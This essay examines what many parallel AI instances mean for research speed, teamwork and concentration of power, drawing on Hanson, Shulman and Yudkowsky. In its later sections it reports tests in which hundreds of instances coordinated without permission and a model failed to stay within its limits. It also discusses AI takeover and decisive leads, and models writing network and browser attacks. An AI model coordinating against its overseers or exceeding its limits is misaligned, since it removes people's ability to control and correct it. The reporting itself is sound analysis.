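Sumner ran about 50 workflows over the 11 days, with up to four at once and 16 instances in each. He first spent three hours with Claude writing a translation guide and tried it on three files before the instances started on all 1,448. For each file, one instance wrote the Rust version, two others looked for mistakes and another made the corrections. At the peak they produced about 1,300 lines a minute.

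The instances wrote 690 million tokens in total. A single instance writing nonstop at 60 tokens a second, about the speed of the similar Claude Fable 5.1, would have needed 133 days, so running instances in parallel made the writing about 12 times as fast. If all 64 instances ran throughout, each wrote only about 11 tokens a second on average, because they also spent time reading and waiting for slow commands to finish. They took in 5.9 billion new tokens, more than eight times as many as they wrote, and far more often reread text they had already processed.

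Sumner's guess also allows a rough comparison with people. It implies that the instances together worked about 33 times as fast as the engineers would have, since eleven days is about a thirty-third of a year. There were 21 times as many instances as engineers, and an instance that runs day and night works 4.4 times the hours of an engineer who works 2,000 hours a year. If an instance got as much done per hour as an engineer, the work would have gone 93 times as fast, so each instance did only about a third as much per hour.

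That fraction is uncertain. Sumner's log has many hours with hardly any activity, so the average number of active instances may have been lower than 64. If it was 23, each instance did as much per hour as an engineer. If three engineers could have done the job in six months, each instance did half as much as this calculation suggests. In either case, the project gives little sign that the instances think 60 times as fast as people, although they write about 60 times as fast as people type. The project saved time mostly because many instances worked without stopping.

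The stages that had to happen in order took most of the 11 days. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation took about two days and that fixing the compiler errors, of which Sumner counted about 16,000, took about 12 hours. Most of the remaining eight days went on making the program run and pass its tests. An instance could fix an error only after a test had found it, and some errors appeared only once others were gone. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23, and clearing the rest on Linux took another day and a half. If the translation had taken no time, Sumner would have finished on the ninth day instead of the eleventh.

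Most software projects are harder to divide and check than the Bun translation. The instances could see from the old code exactly what each file should do, and Bun already had about 60,000 tests that did not depend on the language it was written in. Even so, Sumner lists 19 bugs that the translation introduced, all since fixed.

### What faster thinking does for research

Computer engineers have a formula for this kind of limit, known as Amdahl's law. If a share w of a project's time cannot be shortened and the rest goes s times as fast, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

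1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

If 20% of the time in a research project is spent waiting for experiments and the rest is spent thinking, making the thinking 50 times as fast makes the whole project about 4.6 times as fast. However fast the thinking gets, the overall speedup stays below five.

| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times as fast | 50 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.96 | 2.0 |
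| 20% | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 14.5 | 19.6 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 34 | 91 |

The last column shows that the limit would apply just as much to an emulated scientist running at Hanson's typical speed.

The law treats the waiting time as fixed, but a team that thinks fast has good reason to shorten it. Suppose a project has 40 weeks of thinking and ten experiments that last a week each. If the team thinks 50 times as fast, the project takes 10.8 weeks instead of 50. If it also runs the experiments in pairs, the project takes 5.8 weeks, which is 8.6 times as fast as the original. Running them in pairs needs twice the equipment and wastes some work, because the result of one experiment would sometimes have shown that the next was pointless. A team can do this with computer experiments if it has spare chips, but it can't speed up a cell culture or a clinical trial.

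### More instances or faster ones

A research group with the twenty H100s from the earlier example could run one instance at 415 tokens a second or a thousand at 39 each. The single instance would be about 11 times as fast, but the thousand together would produce 93 times as many tokens.

Whether a thousand slow instances or one fast instance finishes a project sooner depends on how much of the thinking has to happen in order. By the same formula, if half of it does, as might be true of a long proof, the thousand finish only twice as fast as one slow instance would, while the fast one finishes 11 times as fast. If only 1% does, the thousand finish 91 times as fast. The two options are equal when about 9% of the thinking has to happen in order. This assumes that the instances can divide the rest perfectly, which favours the thousand.

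Waiting for experiments makes the choice matter less. If a tenth of the thinking has to happen in order and a slow instance would spend 20% of its time waiting, the project finishes about 3.6 times as fast either way.

A thousand instances can work on a thousand projects in a research field at once. No single project finishes sooner, but the field gets far more results in a year. This is the better use of the chips when the projects are independent. When the choice of each project depends on the last result, as it often does early in a new subject, the projects have to be done one after another, and the field would gain more from the fast instance.

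In AI research, either choice could soon produce more ideas for experiments than a laboratory has computers to test. Extra thinking could then help most in choosing which ideas to test. If the instances could predict which half of the experiments would be uninformative, the laboratory could test twice as many useful ideas on the same computers.

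## Would many copies of one mind work well together?

A thousand instances do a thousand times the work of one only if they don't repeat each other's work or mistakes. Hanson thought emulations would handle this problem fairly well. Copies of one person share every memory and habit up to the moment of copying, so he expected them to trust each other more than relatives, even identical twins, do now.

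### Train one, copy many

Each extra copy makes training cheaper per worker. Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for any type of job has to cover the hardware plus each copy's share of the training cost. If training a heart surgeon costs $3 million, that share is $300,000 with ten copies doing the job and $3 with a million. An employer could therefore train one emulation for decades, or train a hundred in different ways and copy only the best. Hanson expected employers to want a lot of variety among trainees but very little among workers.

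Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* reports that Hanson imagined billions or even trillions of copies in each of his thousand leading clans.

Most copies would not last long. Hanson calls a copy a "spur" if an emulation makes it at the start of a working day and it retires or ends when the day is over. An emulation that works 12 hours a day also needs hardware for the other 12, so a copy that only works costs about half as much per hour of work. Hanson puts the saving at a factor of two or three. He expected many spurs to last only about an hour. *Book Review* reproduces a passage in which he notes that people lose about 0.1% of their mental performance with every minute of work and need a break after an hour or two.

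*Book Review* imagines a hospital that saves the state of an emulated surgeon after a good night's sleep. It runs a copy until the copy tires, then deletes it and starts another from the same saved state. Or an emulation could spend every day on holiday while a thousand copies of it, each remembering only holidays, do a day's work and then end.

Hanson names the loss of learning as the drawback of short-lived copies. A surgeon who starts every shift from the same saved state never gets better at operating.

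Such copies could also help emulations keep secrets. Suppose one emulation wants to convince another that a plan is sound without revealing it. Each puts a copy of itself into a sealed computer, which Hanson calls a safe. The two copies discuss the plan, the safe outputs only a yes or no, and both copies are then deleted.

Employers could copy whole teams of emulations. In Hanson's scenario, where demand for a type of work is very large, teammates are created together, socialise mostly with each other, and end or retire together. His chapter *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014) predicts that emulations would base their identity less on their own personalities and more on their team. Today a firm with an excellent team cannot staff a second branch with the same people. *The Age of Em*, in a passage the economist Bryan Caplan discusses at Econlib, argues that copying teams would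 let productive firms displace weaker ones much faster.

Clans would vouch for their members. An employer who had never met a particular copy could look up how thousands of other copies had done in similar jobs, and could hold the clan liable if the new hire stole. Hanson therefore expected clans to borrow money, negotiate with employers and act in politics as units. But loyalty within a clan would cause trouble when a manager had to choose between a copy of herself and a better candidate, and he thought firms would need strong policies against nepotism.

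Caplan agreed about copied teams but asked whether innovators copied from so few originals would be varied enough to keep finding the small improvements that Hanson counted on. Hanson expected teams to mix thinking styles and sources of information, which would help, but he also expected clans to discourage open disagreement among their members.

### Shulman's superorganisms

Shulman started from the same short-lived copies but reached a more radical conclusion. He called a group of related emulations a "superorganism" if each was ready to sacrifice itself for the group's aims.

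Shulman's simplest example is a group that regularly saves its members' states and finds the moment at which one of them worked best. For every short task, the group runs a copy from that moment and then deletes the copy. He thought this might raise output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The group could also teach a subject to a million copies by different methods, start the next round from the best pupils, and delete the rest. These gains would build on each other. An emulation that cared mainly about its own survival would try to escape from either scheme.

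Competition would then favour the groups that accept deletion. Suppose every copy needs hardware that rents for $8,000 a year, and wages have fallen to that level. If a superorganism's copies do 10% more work on the same hardware, they can pay $8,800 for it. As the rent rises towards that figure, emulations that look after themselves can no longer afford the hardware.

Shulman thought some people already had suitable attitudes. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought the person dies. He granted that this question is about a person's future self, not a copy living alongside them. But he argued that a soldier who would die for her country once might do so any number of times if other copies could carry on her life.

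Deleting copies would also keep the group loyal. Its members could test one saved state thoroughly, copy it as often as they liked, and replace each copy before experience changed its values. Shulman concluded that any number of such copies could cooperate without contracts or courts. For example, if an improved emulation copied itself freely, wages would fall and whoever had paid for the improvement would earn little, but members of a superorganism would limit their own numbers even without a patent. A firm has to pay and supervise employees whose aims differ from its own, which gets harder as it grows. Shulman's group would avoid this difficulty even if it were as large as a government.

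### Hanson's reply

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson answered that shared values are hard to maintain in large groups. Values are more alike within a single brain than within a family, and more alike within a team than within a nation. The parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, which may change their values, and preventing this could take a lot of resources.

Deleting copies early does prevent it, but the group loses what those copies learned. Hanson saw no easy way to merge the minds of copies that had adapted to different tasks. A group that runs everything from one saved state therefore has to use a worker who is good on average but may be much worse at each task than a specialist.

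He also thought that ordinary property rights, contracts and trade would achieve most of Shulman's gains cheaply. An emulation could agree before it was copied that the copy would receive certain resources and end when it could no longer pay to live. Clans would already need property rights to stop other clans from robbing or enslaving them, so applying the same rules among their own members would cost little more.

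Hanson conceded that copies of one intensely trained worker would coordinate somewhat better than strangers, so organisations of emulations might be larger than today's. He saw no reason for them to grow to the size of a civilisation.

Hanson and Shulman both expected huge numbers of copies to accept being temporary, so they differ mainly over how large a loyal group can get. Under Hanson's contracts, a copy that agreed to end may change its mind, and someone then has to enforce the agreement. Shulman's groups avoid that problem but lose most of what their members learn. His case would be much stronger if engineers could combine the experience of many copies in one mind.

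### Instances as short-lived copies

Language-model agents already work much as Hanson's temporary copies would. Every instance is an exact copy, never gets tired, and usually ends when its task does. The owner also does not have to find a person who is willing to be deleted.

Dwarkesh Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) takes this much further. Patel imagines descendants of today's models, rather than emulations, that can do almost anything a person can. He is only 25% sure that his picture is roughly right. In it, a firm could copy its best engineer a million times, with all her judgement and unwritten knowledge, or set copies of one proven team to work on a thousand projects. Copies of the chief executive could replace all of Google's 30,000 middle managers. These copies would share the chief executive's aims, so the firm would no longer have employees pursuing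 their own.

Patel also expects the central mind to reabsorb what its copies learn, through summaries or direct changes to its parameters. Hanson thought this kind of merging too difficult for emulations. Even so, Patel is closer to Hanson than to Shulman on how large firms will grow. He expects them to become much larger but doubts that one will inevitably absorb the economy, because a firm's internal plans need correction from profits and losses, and a very large firm may drift away from market demand.

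### What an instance can pass on

An instance's parameters normally stay the same while it works, so what it learns about a project exists only in the text it has read and written, and is lost when the task ends unless someone saves it. After a thousand instances have spent a year on the same customer's software, each can start the next day knowing nothing about it, whereas a copied person would remember a year spent in a job.

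The usual remedy is to let agents write notes for their successors. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes memory as a structural problem in the AI Village, where agents depend on these notes. One agent, running on DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote that it would read its own memory the next day and believe it. A mistake in the notes can therefore mislead every later instance that reads them.

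Notes help with facts and decisions. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) found that a decision recorded in one session kept an agent in a later session from repeating a mistake, and that strong and weak models gained equally. Equal gains are what one would expect if the benefit comes from the information itself. Notes are much less likely to carry skill, just as a surgeon could not pass on her skill in a memo.

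Instances learn nothing lasting from their own work, but developers can also train the next model on records of work by millions of them. Every later instance then starts with whatever the training captured. This is a slow and partial form of Patel's merging. Hanson's emulations would each learn every day, but they would have no way to pool what they learned. It is unclear how well such training would teach a model the habits of one particular office.

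### Teams of instances against a single one

Developers run agents in very large numbers. Anthropic had about 30,000 working at a time on one internal platform in September 2026, though not necessarily together. Teams that share a task can run into trouble at a much smaller size. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams of agents built web applications. Token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight and rose in larger teams, as coordination took up more of the effort.

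Some of this waste is easy to avoid. In *Before the Pull Request*, Sarkar (2026) tested a shared log in which coding agents record the tasks they have claimed. The log cut the share of work that duplicated a teammate's task from 78% to zero, and useful output more than tripled. Sarkar built the tool himself, but the result is plausible because duplicated work is easy to count and agents can't avoid it if they can't see what their teammates are doing.

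To test whether working together helps, researchers have to give a single instance the same resources as the team. Many studies instead compared a team with one quick answer from one instance. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, searched nine published studies for fairer comparisons, in which the single instance had a matched budget or could answer several times and vote among its answers. In these comparisons, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than the single instance. Teams had beaten the quick answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those they no longer won once the single instance could vote.

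One of the nine studies tested debate, in which several instances answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Across 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five instances 71.5%, and a vote over five independent answers 74.7%. The debate beat the single answer only because it included more attempts.

The vote was also much cheaper, because debaters have to read each other. If K instances debate for T rounds, the tokens would pay for

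KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

independent answers, where r is the answer's share of the combined length of question and answer. With five instances, two rounds, and answers as long as the questions, that is 20 answers, four times as many as the vote used.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a reason for the poor results. If all the instances have read the same material, no message can contain evidence that its reader lacks. Talking can still help by prompting more thought, but so can letting one instance think for longer. Discussion can also spoil correct answers. If each round corrects a share c of the wrong answers and spoils a share s of the right ones, accuracy falls whenever it starts above

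c / (c + s)

For example, if c is 30% and s is 10%, discussion worsens any group that is already right more than 75% of the time.

Teams should have an advantage when each member holds different evidence, but they do not always benefit from it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave each instance of an open-weight model some of the clues to a four-choice question. After debating, the instances did worse than random guessing. The experiment did not test leading models, which may be better at sharing clues.

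On longer tasks, how well a team of agents does depends on whether the work can be divided. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared 260 set-ups on six benchmarks with equal computing budgets. Teams under a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent at financial analysis, where members can look into separate questions. On a planning task in which every step depends on the last, all the teams did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Adding agents also tended to reduce performance once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. If that holds, better models would gain less from teams on any given task, though their owners may respond by giving them harder tasks.

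Kim and colleagues also found that mistakes multiplied about 17-fold when agents worked without checks, and about fourfold when a coordinator reviewed their work. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that one agent matched or beat teams on questions that require linking several facts, when both were allowed the same number of reasoning tokens.

These comparisons hold cost equal but don't account for time. The Bun translation would have taken one instance months to write, and its owner might gladly have paid for some wasted tokens to finish it in 11 days.

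### The same mistakes

Instances of one model share their faults as well as their skills. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) had three instances of the same model infer what a teammate wanted or intended from its behaviour.

| | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One instance is wrong | 32% | 11% |
| All three are wrong | 16% | 9% |
| All three would be wrong if errors were independent | 3.4% | 0.15% |

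Claude Opus 5.5 makes a third as many mistakes as GPT-5.4-mini, but asking three instances the same question catches a smaller share of them. When one instance of GPT-5.4-mini is wrong, the other two are both wrong half the time. With Claude Opus 5.5, this happens about four fifths of the time. People show the same pattern, but more weakly.

Statisticians express the loss as an effective number of independent judges. If N judges' errors have a correlation of ρ, together they are worth

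N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand instances are worth two. At 0.2 they are worth five, and even a million would be worth no more.

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) measured the effect in teams of up to 30 instances, using 13 small open-weight models. On school mathematics problems, a single instance was right 34% of the time, and at least one of 30 was right 54% of the time. Voting achieved almost none of that possible gain, because a large vote only gives the model's most common answer. On rough numerical estimates, about 87% of the squared error came from bias shared by all of a model's instances, which averaging cannot remove. The models had to give each answer before explaining it, which may be why voting helped them less than it helped the models in the debate study.

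Mixing models from different developers does not reliably prevent shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, analysed 174,384 votes by 28 models. In their theory, shared errors set a minimum error rate for a majority vote, however many models take part.

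Extra instances are more useful when a reliable test can check their work. If a computer can recognise a correct program or proof, only one of a thousand attempts has to succeed, and the owner can use the best answer instead of the most common one. The Bun translation had about 60,000 such tests. A law firm that asks a thousand instances whether a contract is sound has no such test, and every instance may miss the same flaw.

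Shared errors can even be an advantage, as Beaumaster and Schrater point out. Suppose two instances are each wrong 20% of the time. If a project fails when either is wrong, it fails 36% of the time with independent errors and 20% with fully shared ones. If it fails only when both are wrong, it fails 4% of the time with independent errors and still 20% with fully shared ones. Copies therefore suit work in which every part has to be right, but they are poor at checking each other.

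Hanson's emulations would probably have the same trouble within a clan, since copies of one trained lawyer would overlook the same clause. But the copies' errors should become less alike as they gain different experience, and Hanson's mixed teams would include members of other clans. Shulman's superorganisms would be the most prone to shared errors, because their temporary copies would not live long enough to diverge.

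The copies' shared faults could include a tendency to break rules. METR found in August 2026 that hundreds of instances in a test had coordinated without permission. Shulman relied on testing one saved state thoroughly before copying it, which works only if the tests include the situations the copies will meet. If the tests miss a situation in which the original would break the rules, every copy is likely to break them there too.

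## Would power stay spread among many competitors?

Hanson's forecasts of cheap labour and fast growth assume that many owners of copies of emulated workers compete. If one company owned all the copies, it could keep the price of their work high and decide what they built. The number of rivals that survive a takeoff depends on how far ahead the leading project can get. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in blog posts in late 2008.

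### A company that keeps its tools to itself

In the first posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Hanson imagines a company called UberTool that has found a set of tools especially good for improving one another. It may sell a few minor patents, but it keeps its main improvements to itself, using each better tool to build the next, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

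The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing, but within a few years he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson doubted that even a trip to the future to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because a useful tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

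Hanson gave AI Impacts two kinds of evidence that innovation mostly comes in small pieces. In every academic field, the most cited papers receive only a modest share of all citations. From about 1800 on, the performance of the best locomotive of each period rose fairly smoothly. The citation evidence is weak because researchers stop citing a result once everyone knows it, so citation counts may understate the importance of the biggest ideas. The locomotive evidence is better, but it covers only one technology.

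Hanson also listed conditions that keep the best competitor from getting far ahead. If firms buy from one another, the leader's suppliers grow along with it. If information leaks, rivals can copy what works, and common standards make copying easier. He thought leaks were the main reason many groups survived the rise of farming and industry, whereas one early form of life seems to have wiped out all the others.

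### Insights that compound

Yudkowsky accepted the whole list but added a condition he called recursivity, meaning the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. Engelbart's tools made his programmers somewhat more productive but did not change their brains. An AI that improved its own design would be better at finding the next improvement, and the gains could build up inside one system without outside help. Yudkowsky's precedent was the first self-copying molecule, which had no trading partners because nothing else around it could accumulate improvements.

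He described three kinds of technological landscape. On smooth ground, nobody dominates even if competitors share nothing. On a moderate slope, a competitor that hoards its discoveries can pull ahead, but sharing keeps the group together. On a landscape with cliffs, a single further discovery lets its owner take over the world if it chooses, even if it shared its earlier discoveries. He put nanotechnology in the second category and AI in the third.

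Hanson answered that fear alone could produce such a race. If each group believes its rivals want total victory, none will share, and any big technology then looks winner-take-all. He wanted an argument that AI would favor the leader more sharply than every earlier technology had. Yudkowsky thought self-fulfilling fears mattered only if the leader's advantage was moderate, since an extreme advantage would exist whether or not anyone feared it.

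Hanson thought there was less than a 1% chance that a single hand-written AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and took Yudkowsky to put the chance at over 10%. If no such AI ever appears, that will be only weak evidence for the lower estimate. A forecaster who said 1% would have given that outcome a probability of 0.99, and one who said 10% would have given it 0.90, so it favours the first forecaster by a factor of only 1.1.

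### How a lead becomes permanent

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls a lead decisive if it would let a project achieve complete world domination. Whether the leader gets that far ahead depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the gap between competitors. If the takeoff lasts weeks and the nearest rival is six months behind, the leader finishes before the rival starts, but if it lasts decades, many projects go through it at the same time.

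The same comparison works with doubling times. If a quantity such as output doubles every D months and a follower is L months behind on the same path, the leader has

2^(L/D)

times as much. The table uses two gaps that come up again in the record of language models.

| Doubling time | Follower seven weeks behind | Follower seven months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | Leader has 0.6% more | 3% more |
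| 4 months | 1.3 times as much | 3.4 times |
| 1 month | 3 times | 128 times |

A leader's head start that hardly matters in today's economy would be overwhelming in Hanson's faster-growing one, unless followers also copied faster. They might if machines do the copying, but building a chip factory or negotiating a licence may not speed up as much.

Even a decisive lead need not end in domination. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union did not test one until August 1949, but the United States did not conquer the world in those four years. Bostrom argues that this restraint is poor evidence about AI, because governments are unsure of success, divided internally and often content with what they have, while a machine with a simple goal might have none of these traits.

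He also argues that a world of many powers might not last. A second technological jump, such as the change from emulations to designed AI, could give somebody the lead that the first jump did not. Groups of loyal copies could grow larger than any present organisation. The powers might also unite by treaty if machines made promises easier to check and enforce. Hanson's forecast is vulnerable to the first possibility, since he expected the emulation era to give way to something else within a year or two.

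### Which arguments need emulations

Small innovations, trade and leaks would limit how far a leader could pull ahead, whether the workers were emulations or other machines. Yudkowsky's scenario, in which insights compound, requires a mind whose design someone can improve. Hanson assumed this would be impossible with emulations for a long time.

Hanson's forecast of continued competition depends heavily on the assumption that minds are hard to redesign. Emulations would therefore differ little in design. Every company would run human brains on similar models of brain cells, and a company with twice as many computers would have about twice as many workers. A company could lead by having more hardware, starting earlier or scanning better people, but rivals could buy more hardware too, and an early start would matter less over time. The assumption does not hold for language models, whose developers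 change the design with every generation.

Emulation could still produce a single winner. Hanson granted that if computers were already cheap when a group made the last breakthrough in cell models, that group could gain enormous wealth, and might turn it into military power if it thought it was in a total war. Yudkowsky thought a one-day lead might be enough to win if advanced nanotechnology already existed, since the emulations could rebuild their hardware within hours.

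Hanson hoped that ordinary people would keep their property and live off it. Shulman argued that this requires emulations obedient enough not to seize the property, but that a government could use a population of such obedient emulations to take over the world. He doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood this would leave the technology to a private company.

### Seven weeks at the top

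The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough record of which models have led. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* (The Decoder) reports that the top position changed 17 times from then to June 2026, and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. At least two more changes followed. GPT-6 Astra set a record in September, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 broke it in November with a score of 174.

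Some of these changes happened when a developer overtook its own earlier model. Globaia, an independent website that uses Epoch AI's data, counts only 12 times that the record passed from one developer to another. By that count, each leading developer has held the record for nearly three months on average since early 2024.

Some leads may not have been real. At the index's recent pace of about 14 points a year, seven weeks of progress is about two points. Epoch AI gives o1 a score of 142.7 (90% interval 140.9 to 143.7) and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which replaced it at the top, a score of 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3). The intervals overlap, so the order of two neighbours on the list is uncertain. This makes the count of lead changes less reliable, but it strengthens the impression that the leaders are close together.

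Results on another index are similar. In late October, models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were within two points of one another on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took second place on the index and Google released a slightly better successor to its leading model, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

Ideas seem to leak between these companies. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. By the end of March 2025, Google led Epoch AI's index with a model of the same kind. Six and a half months is long compared with the usual stay at the top, but far too short for OpenAI to have built an advantage that nobody could copy.

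### The followers

Companies that publish their models' parameters are a little further behind. Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about four months. The true gap may be larger, because developers can tune models to do well on particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI cites some evidence that open-weight developers do so. The gap was still clear in late September, when Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis's index with 58. Xiaomi claimed a score of 46.3 for its best open-weight model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (September 2026).

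Many open-weight models are Chinese, and estimates of China's lag mostly fall between a few months and a year. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that DeepSeek put its V4 model three to six months behind the leaders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead.

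Lags of this size support Hanson's argument about leaks, but they don't show that followers can take the lead, because a company that copies what already works can stay seven months behind indefinitely. On Epoch AI's index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States.

### Who has the chips

Few organisations can take part in this race. According to Bogaart and colleagues, new AI computing capacity doubles about every nine months. A company that wants to keep its share must therefore add about 2.5 times as much each year as it did the year before. Most of the spending comes from a handful of American firms, four of which together planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026. UberTool's plan to develop in secret would be hard to finance at this level of spending, because investors and customers want to see what they are paying for.

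The supply of AI hardware is concentrated at every stage. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, although Google has its own line. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of both companies' chips, and ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the chips' finest patterns. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues.

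Economists often measure concentration by squaring each competitor's share, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the total. With ten equal competitors, the result is ten. With shares of 72% and 10%, it is between 1.8 and 1.9, however the remaining 18% is divided. By this measure, computing capacity is slightly more concentrated than if two countries shared all of it equally. The American government can regulate the data centres on its territory, even though much of their capacity serves foreign customers.

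Hardware is probably a bigger advantage than design in the contest between the two countries. If algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, seven months of progress makes them 1.9 times as efficient, while the United States has received about seven times as much computing capacity. The contest therefore resembles Hanson's race between similar emulations in that much of the lead comes from hardware. But money alone can't close that gap, because a government can forbid hardware sales.

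Chip smuggling helps China only a little. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips reached China through Malaysia. He also reports that China is more exposed than the United States to a disruption in chip supply.

Hanson expected interdependence to hold leaders back, and it does. No AI company could make its own chips from raw materials and keep up. Google and Amazon compete with Anthropic and have also invested in it, so they gain if it wins. But dependence helps the leader when its own country controls something that everyone else needs, because trade spreads power only if buyers can turn to another seller.

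### Models the public cannot use

Public rankings cover only models that outsiders can test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos 5 to the public, so independent testers could not score it. If a company kept a much better model to itself, the rankings would not show its larger lead. The company could also use that model for its own research, which is the most important part of UberTool's plan.

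Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is otherwise scathing about Anthropic, quotes the remark. If he is right, the real lead in early 2026 was longer than the seven-week median. He has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because a model exists for some time before outsiders can measure it.

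Holding a model back did not keep its abilities scarce for long. In April, Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's new GPT-5.5 and found that it could complete a simulated attack on a company network that might take an expert 20 hours. Transformer judged it slightly worse than Mythos at such attacks, and OpenAI sold a version to the public with restrictions on cyber requests. In November, Bogaart and colleagues described a test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, wrote working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked backwards from fixes that had not yet reached users, which is easier than finding an unknown flaw.

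OpenAI later withheld a model too. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, says the company dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given. By November OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra. Both companies restricted models they could have sold, but the restrictions lasted months at most, and their rivals continued in the meantime.

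### Many workers, few owners

So far, competition among developers is strong, at least among the three or four leaders. Competition among states is lopsided, with the United States ahead and China following at a fairly steady distance. Hanson's forecast also included competition among the machine workers, which is almost entirely missing today.

His emulations own property and sign contracts, on their own or through their clans. An employer with a million emulated workers has to deal with a million parties, or at least several hundred clans. If it planned to seize power, some of those workers could refuse or warn others.

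Language-model instances do not own property or sign contracts. Stewart reports an estimate that nearly two billion agents could soon exist, if they run on cheap models. If five companies control the models, those agents amount to at most five independent powers on the developers' side. Shulman's worry about obedient emulations applies more strongly to language models, because developers train them to obey as part of making the product.

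Customers also hold some of the power. Agents follow their customers' instructions, for example when drafting contracts for a law firm, so millions of customers with conflicting aims direct the work from day to day. But the developer decides what the model will refuse, can change it overnight and can stop selling it. Customers can escape this control by running an open-weight model, so the four-month lag affects more than price. It is also roughly the advantage a developer has over customers who would rather not depend on that developer.

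Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, which lets ordinary investors share in its profits. This makes it easier to follow Hanson's advice to own a broad mix of assets, but it gives small shareholders no say in what the instances do.

The instances might also act against their owners, as hundreds did in a test in July when they coordinated without permission. If so, all the instances of one model would probably form a single new power, because copies of a model tend to make the same choices.

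### Slowing down while competing

Two leading developers paused or delayed training their best models in 2026, although a company that does this in a purely competitive market loses ground. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (Anews, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time while it worked on safety and security. On 30 November, Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic had delayed its next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the essay as a sequel to his September call for a slowdown.

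The delay moves the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training on text, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Epoch AI's index supports him, since six weeks is most of the median stay at the top. But Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 three weeks before the announcement, and the delay's effect will show only when the next model is due.

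Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and that the company alone decides when its security is good enough. But the essay accepts that the delay happened, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share-sale prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, but funds that track a stock index had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

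Anthropic also promised that when a model advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research into making later models more capable, though safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on all leading developers, at least at first. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* that OpenAI and Britain's prime minister followed with their own calls to pace AI.

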